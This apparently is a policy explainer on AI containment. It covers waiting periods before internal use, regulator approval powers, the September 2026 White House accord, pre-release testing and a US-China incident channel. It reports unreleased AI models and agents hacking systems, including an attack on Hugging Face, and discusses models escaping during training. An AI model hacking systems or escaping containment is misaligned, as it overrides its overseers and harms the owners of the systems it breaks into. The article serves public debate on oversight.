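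The waiting period would matter most if AI began to improve itself very quickly. If a new generation takes 120 days to build, a 90-day wait raises the total to 210 days. If AI cuts the work to 30 days, the same wait quadruples the time per generation, from 30 days to 120. However fast the AI worked, a 90-day wait would limit developers to about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait to about six. But the wait wouldn't keep the model in a box, since it restricts only one use of the model.

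The power to block a model comes closer to a containment rule, because a regulator could make a secure box a condition of approval. Unlike a law limited to public releases, assessments before internal use would also have covered the unreleased models that attacked Hugging Face.

Amodei calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, AI has great benefits, and he thinks people can build it safely. He has a commercial interest in that conclusion, although he says Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI want to go further and stop training new models. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. Casar describes the target as "AI too powerful for humans to control", which leaves it unclear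 whether an oracle in a secure box would be legal.

The Trump administration's main objection to slowing down is that rivals would gain. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, The Straits Times reports. This is a good argument against slowing down alone, but a weaker one against a shared slowdown that both sides can check. If American developers are six months ahead and both countries halve their pace, China would need 12 months to close the same gap. Trust would still be a problem, since either country would gain by secretly keeping its old pace.

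Trump has resisted any limits on AI. Before his September summit with China's leader, Xi Jinping, he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). He softened his position in November, when he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or when the two countries would negotiate them.

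### What companies and governments have agreed

The White House accord that six technology executives signed on 29 September 2026 includes one clause about containment. Each company promises controls to ensure that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The promise is about results, so a company could try to keep it with a box, better training or monitoring, and the clause does not require it to isolate a model.

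Under the accord's other commitments, each company will have an internal team to test the controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee that receives their reports. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, there is no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could pass very different audits. The accord is voluntary. If a signatory's agents repeated the July attack, the company would have broken its promise, but it would face no penalty under the accord beyond having to fix the problem.

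It also covers few developers. Its signatories were the president of OpenAI and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but didn't sign, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes. No Chinese developer signed.

Earlier in the year, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the US government test early versions of their models before public release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Such tests could find a dangerous ability in time to stop a launch. They would offer less protection against a model that escapes during training or while only the company's employees are using it.

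The United States and China agreed in September to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. In November, Bessent said he also expected them to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But neither country has promised to contain its AI systems.

The warnings could still be useful, though they could cover only incidents that somebody has noticed. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that one likely reason for an alert would be an agent breaking into computers in either country. He said both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*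 (2026) reports that, as of mid-November, public statements didn't explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Trump and Xi also agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent. This is similar to the idea of an oracle. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the two governments left this agreement out of their written statements. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions people must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

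A binding American law became more likely in November, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) expects them to get some Republican help but still have difficulty passing one, partly because Trump has objected to anything that might hold the industry back. If he vetoed a bill and every member voted, Congress would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate to override him. Democrats have at least 259 and 56, so they would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Lau and colleagues think the states may act sooner, since Democrats also took full control of six more.
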